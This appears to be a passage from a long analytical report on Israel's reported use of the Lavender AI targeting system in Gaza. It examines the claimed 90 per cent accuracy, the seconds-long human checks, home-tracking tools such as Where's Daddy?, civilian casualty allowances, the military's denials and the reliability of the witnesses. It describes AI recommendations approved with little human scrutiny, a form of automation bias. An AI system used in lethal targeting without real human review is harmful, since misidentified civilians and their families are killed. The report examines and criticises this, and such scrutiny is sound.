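| None | 37,000 | 33,300 | 3,700 | 90.0% |
| Male/female check | 36,630 | 33,300 | 3,330 | 90.9% |
| Longer review | 33,485 | 31,635 | 1,850 | 94.5% |

If half of the wrong names were women, about the same share as in the general population, the male/female check would raise precision to 94.7 per cent and do slightly better than the longer review. But B. said that most of the mistakes came from phones passed to other men. If he was right, women made up less than half of the wrong names, and probably much less, because the errors also included men who shared an operative's name, policemen and male relatives.

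The sums also show why the short check was attractive. It takes 206 hours and removes 370 wrong names, or one for every 33 minutes of work. The longer review, at an hour a name, removes one for every 20 hours of work. It also removes 1,665 real members from the list, at least until someone finds better evidence against them. Asking whether the person is a man makes sense as a first filter, but according to the sources, no other check followed.

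Whether 20 hours is too long to spend finding one wrongly marked person is a moral and legal judgment. The military planned to bomb that person at home, usually with his family there, so the mistake would rarely kill only him.

The longer review doesn't guarantee 99 per cent precision either. To reach that level without rejecting any real members, analysts would have to catch ten of every eleven errors. They might catch far fewer than half if they had only the data that misled the software, or if they showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough independent checking.

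### Why the 90 per cent may not carry over

All these sums assume that what was true of the sample was true of the list. There are several reasons to doubt that.

B. said the threshold was lowered on days without targets. Lowering it normally reduces precision. Suppose, purely as an example, that the staff drew their sample from a list of 20,000 people and found 90 per cent of them correct. The military then lowers the threshold and adds 17,000 people, of whom 60 per cent are members, and officers check each new name in the same 20 seconds as the old ones. The list now has 37,000 names, of which 8,800 are wrong, so its precision has fallen to 76 per cent, although everyone in the office still remembers the machine as 90 per cent accurate.

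Israel's own estimate of roughly 30,000 Hamas members is another reason to be cautious about the 90 per cent figure. At its peak the list had 37,000 people on it, and 90 per cent of that is 33,300. The share who were militants must therefore have been below 90 per cent, unless members of Islamic Jihad made up the difference or the estimate was too low.

The staff also made their check in the first two weeks of the war. More people later fled, lost their phones or handed them on, so the mistake that B. called the most common was likely to become more frequent after the test. The test may not have measured that mistake at all. A reviewer could find good evidence that a man belongs to Hamas and record a correct result, even if the man's brother now has his phone and the military will follow the brother instead. The sources don't say whether the staff checked who was using each phone. If they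 didn't, these cases come on top of the 10 per cent.

Affiliation with Hamas also does not by itself make someone a lawful target, because Hamas employed police officers and ministry staff as well as fighters. The IDF told the Guardian that a lawful target is a member of an organised armed group, "like the Hamas' military wing", or a person who takes a direct part in hostilities. Abraham writes that the sample tested for affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere in the article he says that the remaining 10 per cent were not members of the military wing at all, which treats affiliation with Hamas and membership of its military wing as the same thing.

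If the people who checked the sample did the same, the 90 per cent includes some men who did not meet the military's own definition. Suppose that of every 100 people on the list, 90 had a connection with Hamas, but only 80 belonged to its military wing, and the other ten worked for the police or the rescue service and took no part in the fighting. On a list of 37,000, the number of people wrongly marked would then double from 3,700 to 7,400. Most of the additional 3,700 would probably be men and so pass the male/female check.

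## From an approved name to an air strike

After an officer approved a name, the military still had to find the man, choose a bomb and estimate who else would die. The sources described these steps to Abraham for his April 2024 article, which the website Transcend has reprinted. By their account, people still made decisions about pace, cost and civilian deaths, but not about whether the man was a militant.

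### Finding the house

According to the sources, everyone in Gaza had a private house with which the surveillance systems could associate them, so software linked people to their homes automatically. Several other programs, including one called Where's Daddy?, tracked thousands of people at once and sent an alert when one of them came home. A targeting officer then marked the house for bombing.

A., an intelligence officer, said the military bombed operatives at home "as a first option" because it was much easier than attacking them during military activity. If so, before any alert arrived, the military had already chosen the home as the place to strike.

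Officers decided whom to track. In the first two weeks of the war, they entered several thousand people into the tracking system, including members of Hamas's elite Nukhba unit, its anti-tank operatives and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. A few weeks later, one source said, they were tracking everyone Lavender had marked. Another source called the method "broad hunting" and said officers copied and pasted names from the lists.

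Relatively low-ranking officers could decide whom to add to the tracking system. One source said that one day, "totally of my own accord", he added about 1,200 people because the number of attacks had fallen. He said this made sense to him at the time, but in retrospect it seemed a serious decision. If the 90 per cent accuracy figure held for those names, about 120 of the people he added did not belong to an armed group. Checking each name for 20 seconds would have taken six hours and 40 minutes. He doesn't mention checking them, although other officers may already have done so.

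The alert was evidence about a phone and did not show who was carrying it. Human Rights Watch says that neither cell tower data nor GPS is accurate enough on its own to locate a phone for a precision attack.

Officers may sometimes have had better evidence that a target was at home. WBOI's review of the film *NAZA*, *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'*, describes Where's Daddy? as using children's words to confirm that their fathers are at home. One soldier said he had used the method on a 12-year-old girl whose phone the military had hacked. A child's words can't show that her father is a militant. The Times of Israel objects that the film never makes clear whether Where's Daddy? is a system or a protocol. It could be both, with software sending the alert and a person listening in.

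### Choosing the bomb

Three sources said the military killed junior operatives only with unguided "dumb" bombs, to save more expensive weapons. These bombs usually destroyed the whole house. The alternative was a "floor bomb", which is more expensive and more precise, and does less damage to the rest of a building.

One source said the military would not strike a junior operative who lived in a high-rise, because it didn't want to use a floor bomb on him. If he lived in a building with only a few floors, officers could kill him and everyone else inside. Two men could therefore have different chances of survival because of the height of their buildings, even if the evidence against them was the same.

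CNN reported in December 2023 that American intelligence estimated about 45 per cent of the munitions Israel's air force had used in Gaza were unguided. The estimate makes the sources' account plausible, but it covers targets of every kind, so it doesn't confirm a special rule for junior operatives.

C., who worked with several of the automated programs, said the only remaining question was whether the expected collateral damage allowed an attack on the building. If a strike fell through, officers moved on to the next target: "You have another 36,000 waiting." An officer who doubted a name could therefore have skipped it with little military loss. But when the sources describe dropping a strike, the reason they give is the number of civilians or the price of the bomb.

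### The number of deaths allowed in advance

According to the sources, officers targeting junior operatives compared the expected number of civilian deaths with a limit the military had already set. The limit applied regardless of the man's rank, age or military importance. This saved time, because nobody had to weigh the value of killing that particular man against the harm to the people around him.

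The sources disagree about the number. In a December 2024 investigation, The Washington Post added a figure from Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights organisation that collects soldiers' testimony. Kingsley also reported on the rules in The New York Times that month.

| Account | Civilian deaths allowed | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| One of Abraham's sources | Up to 20 | Junior operatives, first weeks of the war |
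| Another of his sources | Up to 15 | Junior operatives, first weeks of the war |
| B. | 15, then 5, then more again | Junior operatives; the limit fell after a week |
| Breaking the Silence | About 15 | A low-level Hamas member |
| Kingsley | Up to 20 | Strikes that mid-ranking officers could approve from 7 October |

Some of the disagreement may come from timing, since B. said the number "went up and down". When the limit fell to five, attacks became very difficult because officers couldn't bomb a house if the whole family was at home, so it evidently stopped some strikes. B. said "they raised the number again" afterwards.

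All these figures are high by earlier standards. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told The Washington Post that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for each high-level militant. Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, said in 2021 that the accepted number of civilian deaths for a low-level commander had typically been zero. He needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

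### Who could approve a strike

Kingsley's investigation is the best evidence on who held this authority, because it drew on dozens of military records and on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. According to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026), it traced the change to an order the military issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October, while fighting continued in southern Israel. The order let mid-ranking officers approve attacks that risked killing up to 20 civilians, on a much wider range of targets that included low-ranking fighters. The news site Nukta adds that the order allowed attacks on rank-and-file militants at home among relatives and neighbours, not only when they were alone outside.

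The military told The New York Times that it had changed its rules of engagement but had consistently used methods that "adhere to the rules of law", The Forward reported. In a published reply, the IDF denied giving commanders "sweeping authority" to endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. It said every commander must assess each strike individually. Its regulations may change which level of command decides, and may require more senior approval when the expected harm passes certain numbers.

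The military repeated the denial in October 2026. Fabian quotes it in *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’* as saying that its directives "have never granted automatic authorization" for strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk. In *The airstrikes we canceled*, a reservist who worked in air force planning similarly says the estimate restrains strikes by leading planners to use smaller bombs, change the timing or call off strikes. He says some strikes need approval from the chief of staff or the defence minister.

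These accounts differ mainly over whether the approving officer weighed each case. The military agrees that it used numbers to decide how senior that officer had to be, and an officer with authority to risk 20 lives did not have to use it. Abraham's sources say that nobody weighed individual cases when the targets were junior operatives, and A. said that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist".

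A strike within a mid-ranking officer's limit did not need to go to anyone more senior, so there was one fewer person who might have questioned the name of a wrongly marked man. Careful weighing would not necessarily have helped him, because the estimate covers the civilians around the target and assumes the target is a militant. If he is a civilian too, killing him brings no military gain to weigh against the other deaths.

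### Counting people without looking

In previous wars, intelligence staff spent a lot of time verifying how many people were in a house before the air force bombed it. The sources said the military largely abandoned this after 7 October and relied on software. The program took the number of people who had lived in the house before the war, based on the building's size and a list of residents, and reduced it according to how many people had supposedly left the neighbourhood:

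**estimated civilians in the house = residents before the war × share of the neighbourhood still there**

If half of a neighbourhood's residents had left, the model counted a house with ten residents as having five, and the result was sometimes not a whole number. The sources said that, to save time, officers did not watch the house to check the estimate. One source said the model "was not connected to reality" and recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it. Kingsley's investigation also described a "crude statistical model", according to Nukta.

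A soldier told The Washington Post how his unit had to estimate the risk to civilians for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower and divided the total by the number of people thought to live in the district. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the system showed green, and the unit could pass the building to a commander, who decided whether to bomb it.

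The soldier said the formula took no account of phones that were off or out of power, or of children without phones. Before the war Gaza had about 0.45 active mobile subscriptions per resident. If analysts counted each phone as one person, a district that nobody had left would have appeared 45 per cent full, and one with 55 per cent of its people still there would have shown green. Power cuts would have made the undercount worse. Human Rights Watch also found figures for each of 620 blocks of Gaza, which the military had apparently put online by mistake. The population figures were consistent with a ten-year-old census.

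Other people describe a better method. Two people told The Washington Post that the software combined phone signals with image recognition on drone footage. The reservist also mentions aerial imagery, and says teams considered whether people had heeded evacuation calls. But he concedes that the count was "never exact", and he too describes comparing the current population of a neighbourhood, street or block with its pre-war population, which gives an average for an area.

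An average can be right for an area but badly wrong for the house that officers want to bomb. Suppose a neighbourhood has 100 houses with ten civilians in each, and everyone leaves 75 of them. The software would estimate 2.5 people in every house, but 75 houses are empty and the other 25 still have ten civilians each.

But the air force bombed houses where a tracking program had just detected someone, not houses chosen at random. In this example, those houses are among the 25 occupied ones, so the true number is ten, four times the estimate. The strike would appear to meet a limit of five even though twice that many civilians were inside. Software could correct for this by treating the alert itself as evidence that the family was at home, but no source reports that it did. A commander could consider the estimate carefully and still approve a strike that he would have rejected with the right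 number.

### When the target had left

The air force did not always bomb as soon as the alert came. One source said officers understood that a target was at home at 8 p.m., but the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then he had moved to another house with his family. Two other families with children were in the bombed building.

Three sources said they had witnessed a strike on a family home when the target turned out not to be inside, and one said this had happened to him "many times". Officers sometimes checked the target's location again before the bombing, but at other times they relied on information that he had been there in the last few hours.

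Rechecking the phone's location would not always have shown that the target was away. A soldier in *NAZA* recalled a bombing that killed a man's two young daughters after he had gone out and left his phone behind. Another interviewee said that strikes one night killed the families of several Hamas company commanders who were out fighting. The Times of Israel notes that the film gives no date or other details for those strikes.

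These misses add to the errors caused by wrong names. If 90 per cent of the names were right, and the man was still at home in 80 per cent of strikes whether or not his name was right, a real militant would be in the house in only 72 of every 100 strikes. The 80 per cent figure is hypothetical because no source gives a rate.

### Whether anyone asked again who he was

If officers approved the wrong man at the first check, the error could be discovered only if someone later rechecked his identity. The officers who spoke to Abraham describe no such step for junior operatives. Rechecking the location could show that the phone had moved, but not that Lavender had marked the wrong man.

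The military does describe later reviews. A military source quoted in JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’* said that legal advisers review the intelligence and the operational plan before a commander decides, and that the commander can reject the strike, send it back, or reconsider after approval if new information arrives. The source's description of the legal review is the clearest claim that someone outside the intelligence staff looked again at the evidence against the target.

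The errors a lawyer could catch depended on what was in the file. A high rating and a note that the target was male would not show him that the phone had changed hands, though he could ask for more information. Reviewers may not have known that software had supplied the name. Former officials told The Washington Post that intelligence reports to senior commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source.

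According to the same investigation, analysts took from three minutes to five hours to vet targets from Lavender and the Gospel, longer than the reported 20-second check. Two people familiar with the work said the rules had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, and that the military cut this to one at the start of the war. Another person said that at times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. The reservist writes that intelligence targets need two independent sources, which may be the written rule even if units did not always follow it.

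One intelligence officer told The Washington Post that the military obtained real-time photographs of people in their homes, by a method he would not describe, and used facial recognition to compare them with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The comparison could serve as a second identity check by revealing that another man now had an operative's phone. It would not help a man whom Lavender had wrongly marked if the database held his own picture, because his face would match. Some soldiers worried that nobody was confirming that the people in the photographs were still active members.

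Officers did not necessarily learn of a mistake after the bombing. In earlier wars, intelligence staff checked whether a strike had killed its target and how many civilians had died, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. The sources said the military dropped these checks for strikes on junior operatives to save time, and that officers heard only whether the building had blown up.

The military denies ignoring the aftermath of strikes and says it has reviewed hundreds of incidents, according to JNS's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians*. Both accounts can be true, since hundreds of reviews would cover only a small share of the strikes. But if the sources are right about junior operatives, officers could not use the results of strikes on them to check whether the 90 per cent figure still held.

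## The military's denials and the strength of the testimony

The Israeli military answered these accounts in statements to +972 Magazine and the Guardian in April 2024, a longer explanation that June, and a ten-page reply to the film *NAZA* on 1 October 2026. It flatly denies some of the claims and answers others, including the claim of a seconds-long check, by describing its rules.

### The official answers

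The IDF made its broadest denial in a statement to the Guardian, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives "or tries to predict whether a person is a ...". It called Lavender "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Abraham quotes a narrower answer to +972 Magazine, in which the military denied using AI to incriminate people but said its tools do "assist officers in the process of incrimination".

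On 7 April the military spokesman Nadav Shoshani wrote on social media that the Guardian had described "a mere database", similar to those other armies use. He said an intelligence officer and a field commander must approve every target that comes from intelligence. He also repeated that the database was not a list of operatives eligible for attack. The American news agency UPI (2024) found that distinction unclear. Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas member, so a database of supposed members would in effect be a list of potential targets.

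The distinction is meaningful if the database contains suspects whom an analyst later confirms or clears. It then depends on how well the analyst checks them, which the officers and the military dispute.

The IDF (2024) published its fullest explanation on 18 June, describing a standard operating procedure that binds all intelligence officers. Under the procedure, a trained analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike, and nobody may treat a person as a target solely because he is in Lavender. The military updated the page on 19 October 2026, after the release of *NAZA*, but its description of Lavender still matches the wording The Times of Israel had quoted earlier.

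The military rejects the claim that its tools "autonomously select strike targets". The six officers who spoke to Abraham made a somewhat different claim, that a person approved each name but hardly examined it. Abraham's own wording makes the two claims easy to confuse, since he attributes thousands of deaths to "the AI program's decisions".

The table compares the main claims with the military's published answers from April and June 2024.

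| Reported claim | The military's answer | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender rates people by how likely they are to be militants | It does not use AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist | Denied |
| Lavender marked 37,000 people as potential targets | There is no such kill list, and the database does not list confirmed operatives | Denied |
| An officer spent about 20 seconds checking that the target was a man | Directives require an independent examination | Described differently; the time not addressed |
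| The military approved automatic use of the lists after a sample came out 90 per cent correct | None | Not addressed |
| Officers lowered the threshold on days without targets | None | Not addressed |
| Officers could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians with each junior operative | Commanders assess each strike individually | Denied |
| The military bombed operatives at home as a first option | It rejects any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes | A broader claim denied |
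| The air force used only unguided bombs on junior operatives | A "clear majority" of its munitions are guided, and pilots can drop the others precisely | Described differently |

The military's answer about bombs covers strikes on targets of every kind, so it is compatible with the claim. American intelligence estimated that 45 per cent of the munitions were unguided, which would make the guided ones a majority, but hardly a clear one. The share may have changed in the four months between that estimate and the military's statement.

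### Rules and practice

The sentence most relevant to the 20-second check begins "According to IDF directives, analysts must conduct independent examinations". The existence of that rule is not evidence that officers followed it. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, an April 2024 essay on the law blog Opinio Juris, Elliott pointed out that the IDF had not explicitly denied the 20-second figure. The IDF's June explanation does not mention a time either.

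Other official statements describe practice. The military told +972 Magazine that "each target is examined individually", and its June explanation says an analyst always identifies the target. The account of B., the officer who gave the 20-second figure, is consistent with both statements, since he was an intelligence officer and listened for each man's voice. He and the military disagree about what he had to find out before approving a name.

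An intelligence official told The Washington Post that an officer must sign off on any recommendation from the military's data-processing systems. That is consistent with the account of B., who described himself as a stamp of approval. The rule that Lavender can't be the sole basis for a target is also easier to satisfy than it sounds. According to one of the Post's sources, the only corroboration officers needed at times was that the target was male. An officer who heard a man's voice when checking a highly rated target was no longer relying on Lavender alone, but he had learned almost nothing more about whether the man was a militant.

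The military also told the Post that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process", but it gave no figures. If it has compared the error rates of analysts working with and without Lavender, publishing the results would considerably strengthen its case.

Officials have given one rough figure about what happened in practice. In Ynetnews' *IDF: Hundreds of Gaza targets rejected to protect civilians and hostages*, they said the military had turned down hundreds of targets and that every officer in the process could halt a strike or object to it. This is some evidence that people did reject targets. But the reason officials gave was the danger to civilians and hostages, so the figure doesn't show that anyone removed a man from the list because he wasn't a militant. Hundreds is also a small number compared with the 15,000 targets the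 air force attacked in the first 35 days alone.

### A database or a system that rates people

The military's description of Lavender as a database is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. He described a tool for finding new terrorists that ranked people and applied a threshold. A database on its own returns only what somebody has entered, such as which phones a man has used. To rate him, the military needs a model that compares his records with those of known militants and calculates a new figure.

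However, a database can store ratings that a separate model produces. "Lavender" may officially name only the database, while officers use the name for both. The lecture may also have been about a different tool, as Human Rights Watch acknowledges. In either case, the description "not a system, but simply a database" could be true but omit the most important part.

The statement to the Guardian is harder to defend, because it denies that any part of the IDF uses an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". But the officer in charge had said that his unit used such a tool in 2021. The denial could be literally true if the military had abandoned the tool by April 2024, though that would be surprising after the success he claimed for it. It could also be literally true if the military doesn't regard ranking people by their likeness to known militants as prediction, but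 that is a matter of wording.

In June the military said its tools produce no intelligence that an analyst could not otherwise obtain. That is defensible because a rating depends on records that an analyst could in principle read, but no analyst could compare 2.3 million people by hand. The military also says that the Gospel "suggests" objects for analysts to investigate, but that Lavender only organises and connects data. If that description of Lavender is complete, the officers' account of its lists is wrong.

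Elliott argues that the military's and the officers' accounts can largely be reconciled. He thinks the military correctly describes what the tools were for and how targeting was supposed to work, while the officers describe what happened under pressure in the first weeks. He cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who call the tools a very preliminary part of the process. They say that recommendations then go to a "target room", where lawyers and more senior intelligence officers study them. Mimran adds that these reviewers sometimes reject recommendations.

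This fits most of the evidence about the checks, but it does not explain the blanket denial of prediction or establish what happened in the target rooms. Abraham writes that B. and another source, A., both served in a "target operation room". If Mimran and Dahan mean the same kind of room, two of the witnesses worked where the closer review was supposed to happen.

Elliott supports his argument with the pace of the early bombing. Israel's air force announced that it had attacked 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott estimates that ten lawyers were on duty at any time, a figure he calls generous. If every target had needed a lawyer, each lawyer would have had less than 17 minutes per target.

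In the comments below the essay, a former military lawyer named Cox objected that not every target file needs a lawyer's review. He added that scholars should treat reporting from unnamed sources with extreme caution, because such sources may be biased or poorly informed. Another weakness of the calculation as evidence for the 20-second check is that the 100 hours it covers ended more than a week before the military reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists. The calculation shows that the campaign was hurried, but not how officers later treated a name from Lavender.

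David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, also urged caution, telling The National (2024), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, that the military had given nobody independent access to its system. If things were going wrong, he said, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because the machines were malfunctioning. The officers' account is compatible with that. They say people knew Lavender was wrong on about one name in ten and decided to use its lists anyway, and they do not claim that it broke down.

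### How many people said what

Abraham had six sources for the April 2024 article, but he does not attribute every claim to all of them.

| Claim | Support in the article |
|---|---|
| B. spent about 20 seconds on each target | One source, B. |
| The target's sex was the only required check | "Sources", with no number |
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four sources |
| The rules allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative | Two sources |
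| The air force used only unguided bombs on junior operatives | Three sources |
| The air force bombed a home when the target was out | Three sources |
| Officers lowered the threshold on days without targets | One source, B. |
| Most mistakes came from phones that operatives had passed on | One source, B. |
| The training data included civil defence workers | One source, who worked with the data science team |

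Many of the article's vivid details come from B. If he exaggerated, the 20-second approvals, the lowered threshold and the most common kind of mistake would all be in doubt. The claim that officers had to check only the target's sex would still have some support, because Abraham attributes it to "sources" in the plural.

Readers can also count the same person twice. Abraham writes that one source put the civilian allowance at 20 and another at 15. Elsewhere A. gives 20 and B. gives 15, so A. and B. may well be the two sources. +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian, so the newspaper's report did not add another six witnesses, although UPI wrote that the Guardian had "confirmed" the +972 report.

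B. defended the statistical approach but described his own contribution as worthless. People seldom invent things that make their own work look pointless, which counts in favour of his account. But he also thought that killing so many civilians would help Hamas recruit and make Israelis less safe. He gave this as one reason for agreeing to the interview, so he had a motive to make the policy look bad.

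E. recalled that the mass bombing of junior operatives lasted only a week or two, which also conflicts with the date when the lists were reportedly approved. He said the military stopped mainly to save bombs, because it feared a war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. If he was right, officers may have given the 20-second check to many people whom the air force never tried to bomb at home.

Kingsley's December 2024 investigation for The New York Times suggests a somewhat longer period. According to The Jewish Chronicle's summary, the military began to tighten its targeting rules significantly in early November 2023, and by late January 2024 officers needed special permission for nearly all strikes on lower-ranking operatives who posed no imminent threat. On that timeline, about two weeks passed between the approval of the lists and the first tightening. E. may have remembered the practice ending earlier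 than it did, or he may have described only his own unit. Either way, the practice B. describes was probably limited to a period of weeks, and it would be wrong to apply his figure of 20 seconds to the whole war.

### What other newsrooms found

Three later investigations had their own sources. The Washington Post's is the closest to B.'s account, because one person told the paper that the target's sex was at times the only corroboration required. Two other people told the paper that the military had cut the human-derived intelligence needed to support a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. But the Post also reported that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a target, and even three minutes is nine times as long as B.'s check.

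Kingsley found that units differed in how much they checked, so his report supports B.'s testimony for only some of them. The misread exam list that the Associated Press reported in 2025 supports the claim that the military's systems made serious mistakes, but it also shows that some officers looked beyond the software's output.

Nearly all these witnesses are anonymous, so readers can't rule out that one person spoke to several newspapers. Such overlap is least likely to explain Kingsley's findings, because he interviewed so many people and also used military records. None of the three investigations repeats the 20-second figure as its own finding, and that number still comes from one man. Reporting by several newsrooms supports the wider claim that some officers did not have to examine the evidence against a junior operative.

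Arab News' *‘NAZA’ team spoke to more than 100 sources for film* reports that the Guardian defended *NAZA* by saying the same three organisations had confirmed that the IDF used AI-driven systems and loosened its protections for civilians. The Jewish Chronicle replies that nobody disputes the use of such systems, which the military had publicised in November 2023, and that the other newspapers' findings differed from Abraham's.

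It gives several examples:

- The Washington Post examined the technology for estimating civilian harm and described it as helping Israel to comply with international law, though it also raised concerns about the estimates.
- The New York Times reported that mid-ranking officers could decide on strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. It did not describe blanket permission to kill 20.
- The New York Times also mentioned a limit of 500 civilians, but as a ceiling on the total risk from all the strikes in one day. An interviewee in *NAZA* gave the same number for one strike on one person.

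These differences weaken the claim that other newspapers have confirmed everything Abraham reported, but they all concern civilian deaths around the target. Both newspapers' findings are fairly close to Abraham's on whether anyone examined the evidence against the target himself.

### What *NAZA* adds

Only some of the 24 interviewees in *NAZA* discuss how the military identified militants. At least one helped to develop Lavender and said he had felt "uncomfortable", according to The National (2026). The Times of Israel reports that an interviewee said Lavender identified Hamas members by how they used their mobile phones, with a 15 per cent margin of error. He said it had linked 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members and had "certainly" recommended thousands of people who did not belong to the group.

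If this account is accurate, Lavender is more than a database. The figures differ from those of April 2024, when Abraham's sources spoke of 37,000 people and an error rate of 10 per cent. The larger number could be a count of phones. If so, and if both figures date from the same time, each person on the list had an average of 1.6 to 1.9 phone numbers. The error rates are harder to compare, because "margin of error" could refer to people or phones, and Lavender's accuracy depends on the threshold. If 15 per cent of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked, the number of errors would be 5,550, compared with 3,700 at 10 per cent.

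The same interviewee said that an elderly woman and her family died in a strike based on Lavender's analysis. If Lavender marked the woman herself, then an officer either skipped the male/female check that should have ruled her out or got it wrong. The film gives no date, place or second source for the case.

The developer may not be a new witness, because one of Abraham's sources in 2024 had worked with the team that trained Lavender and could be the same man. Abraham also conducted the interviews for the film, so the film, unlike the three newspaper investigations, is not independent of his earlier reporting.

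### The case against the film

The Times of Israel has published the most detailed criticism of *NAZA* as journalism. It objects that the film includes no independent verification of the testimony and that the filmmakers did not ask the military for comment before releasing it. The film gives no role, age or pseudonym for most interviewees, and the altered voices make it hard to tell one speaker from another. Viewers often can't tell whether several people support a claim, or whether the speaker was involved in the events he describes.

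The newspaper also found subtitles that add words. A soldier who says that "Ahmad and his entire family" are at home is subtitled as saying that they "will die". Another speaks of an approval of "like, 500 for a single person", which is subtitled as "approval once to kill 500 for one human target". The second change is smaller than it looks because the speaker does refer to a single person, but the subtitle removes his vagueness about the number.

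The claim of 500 deaths is the film's most dramatic and one of its weakest. One interviewee makes it, without a date or the name of the target. Ynetnews' *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026) reports that the military called it "completely false" and said nobody could independently verify the man's service or role. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026) reports that in its reply of 1 October, the military said it had never planned, approved or carried out a strike with an expected toll of 500 civilians or anything close to that. The military repeated that such numbers only determine how senior the approving commander must be. It said the real numbers were "much lower" than the film claims, but did not provide them.

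The filmmakers say they verified their sources' identities and the cases they described, and that Guardian editors had access to the underlying material. Outsiders have to take their word for it. The interviewees have good reason to stay anonymous. One told Abraham that "Israel will put me in jail", the Los Angeles Times reports. But The Times of Israel has a point, because the filmmakers could have described each person's role in general terms without identifying them.

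The missing right of reply is also a fault. The military says it asked for a copy of the film and did not receive one, so it sent a representative to a public screening in Bologna. Jewish News' *IDF accuses ‘NAZA’ Gaza documentary of ‘distorting facts’ over civilian deaths* reports that the military then prepared its response from the representative's notes and public material. This does not affect the original 20-second claim, because the military had the chance to answer that claim in April 2024 and did so by citing its directives.

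Other critics focus on matters that have little to do with how officers checked a name. O'Donoghue (2026) wrote *The Real “NAZA”* for HonestReporting, a group that campaigns against what it sees as media bias against Israel. She accuses the filmmakers of selectively editing remarks by Israel's president, Isaac Herzog, and of making unsubstantiated allegations about cases at the International Criminal Court. The Jewish Chronicle complains that the film's title sounds like a blend of "Nazi" and "Gaza" and makes an ordinary military procedure seem sinister, although Israeli officers use the acronym themselves.

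The Jewish Chronicle makes a better point about how the story has changed. In 2024 Abraham reported that the mass strikes on junior operatives took place in the early weeks and had since stopped. The film appears to omit this. The accusation has also grown, from the military tolerating too many civilian deaths in a campaign against Hamas to the claim that "the killing itself was the point". A hurried check of a target's identity does not prove that aim. If killing civilians had been the only purpose, the military would have had little need to check for women or to lower the civilian allowance to five, as B. says it did.

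### Which stage the witnesses saw

The military's main objection to the witnesses is that they saw only part of the process (Shapiro, 2026, *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify*). Most of the interviewees worked in intelligence, where staff propose targets and make early estimates of civilian harm. The decision to strike comes later, so someone who saw only the early stage may mistake a proposal for a decision.

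The Jewish Chronicle developed this argument in November 2026 with the help of two reserve lieutenant colonels. Sarit Zehavi, who helped design the military's procedure for assessing civilian harm, says it is meant to reduce casualties, for instance by changing the weapon, warning residents or cancelling the strike. Yair Miron took part in discussions about strikes during the war and has published a detailed rebuttal of the film. The newspaper notes that the filmmakers, in +972 Magazine, describe most of their witnesses as intelligence officers "working behind screens". It adds that Abraham was wrong to say that such officers "order another strike".

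The Guardian had already replied on 1 October 2026. *El equipo de 'NAZA' habló con más de 100 fuentes* (2026), an article in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, quotes the Guardian as calling the military's description of the 24 participants false. The Guardian said they included officers and soldiers from several stages of targeting, among them intelligence, operations and final authorisation. It added that it and its partners had interviewed more than 100 people over three years, some of them senior commanders directly involved in authorising strikes.

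The Jewish Chronicle finds this evasive, because a combined list of 24 people's jobs does not show that the most serious allegations came from people who took part in final decisions. If the man who spoke of 500 deaths had only heard about the approval, his account is still hearsay, even if somebody else in the film authorised strikes and 100 people off camera support what he said. The objection is fair, and the Guardian's reply does not answer it.

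This argument has much less force against the claims about the 20-second check. An intelligence officer may be a poor witness to what a commander decided, but he has direct knowledge of what he did himself before he approved a name. Miron can describe what commanders and lawyers discussed when they considered a strike, but unless he also worked on the lists, he can't say whether an analyst had read the intelligence before the file reached them. B. can't prove that nobody examined the target's identity again later.

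Some witnesses in the April 2024 article also claimed experience beyond the first stage. One told Abraham that he had personally authorised the bombing of "hundreds" of private homes of alleged junior operatives whom Lavender had marked. He may have meant that he approved the targets and a commander then approved the strikes, which is the confusion The Jewish Chronicle warns about. But Kingsley found that mid-ranking officers could approve some strikes themselves, so he may have meant it literally.

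### Records that would settle the dispute

The military holds, or should hold, records that could resolve most of these disagreements:

- **Logs from Lavender and the programs connected to it.** If the software recorded when an officer opened a name, which files he read and when he approved it, investigators could calculate how long the checks took in each unit and each week.
- **The order that approved automatic use of the lists, and the results of the sample behind it.** These would show what the 90 per cent measured and what officers still had to check.
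- **The Intelligence Directorate's operating procedure as it stood before 7 October 2023 and in the weeks afterwards.** The military has published only a summary of it and says that it updates the procedure as needed.
- **A daily record of the threshold and of the definition of an operative.** Investigators could use it to test B.'s claim that officers attacked "at a lower threshold" when targets ran short.
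- **Files on a random sample of junior operatives whose homes the air force bombed.** They would show what evidence officers had besides the rating. The sample must be random, because the military could otherwise pick its most careful cases.
- **The number of people whom analysts removed because the identification was wrong.** The military would need to count them separately from the strikes that commanders cancelled to protect civilians.

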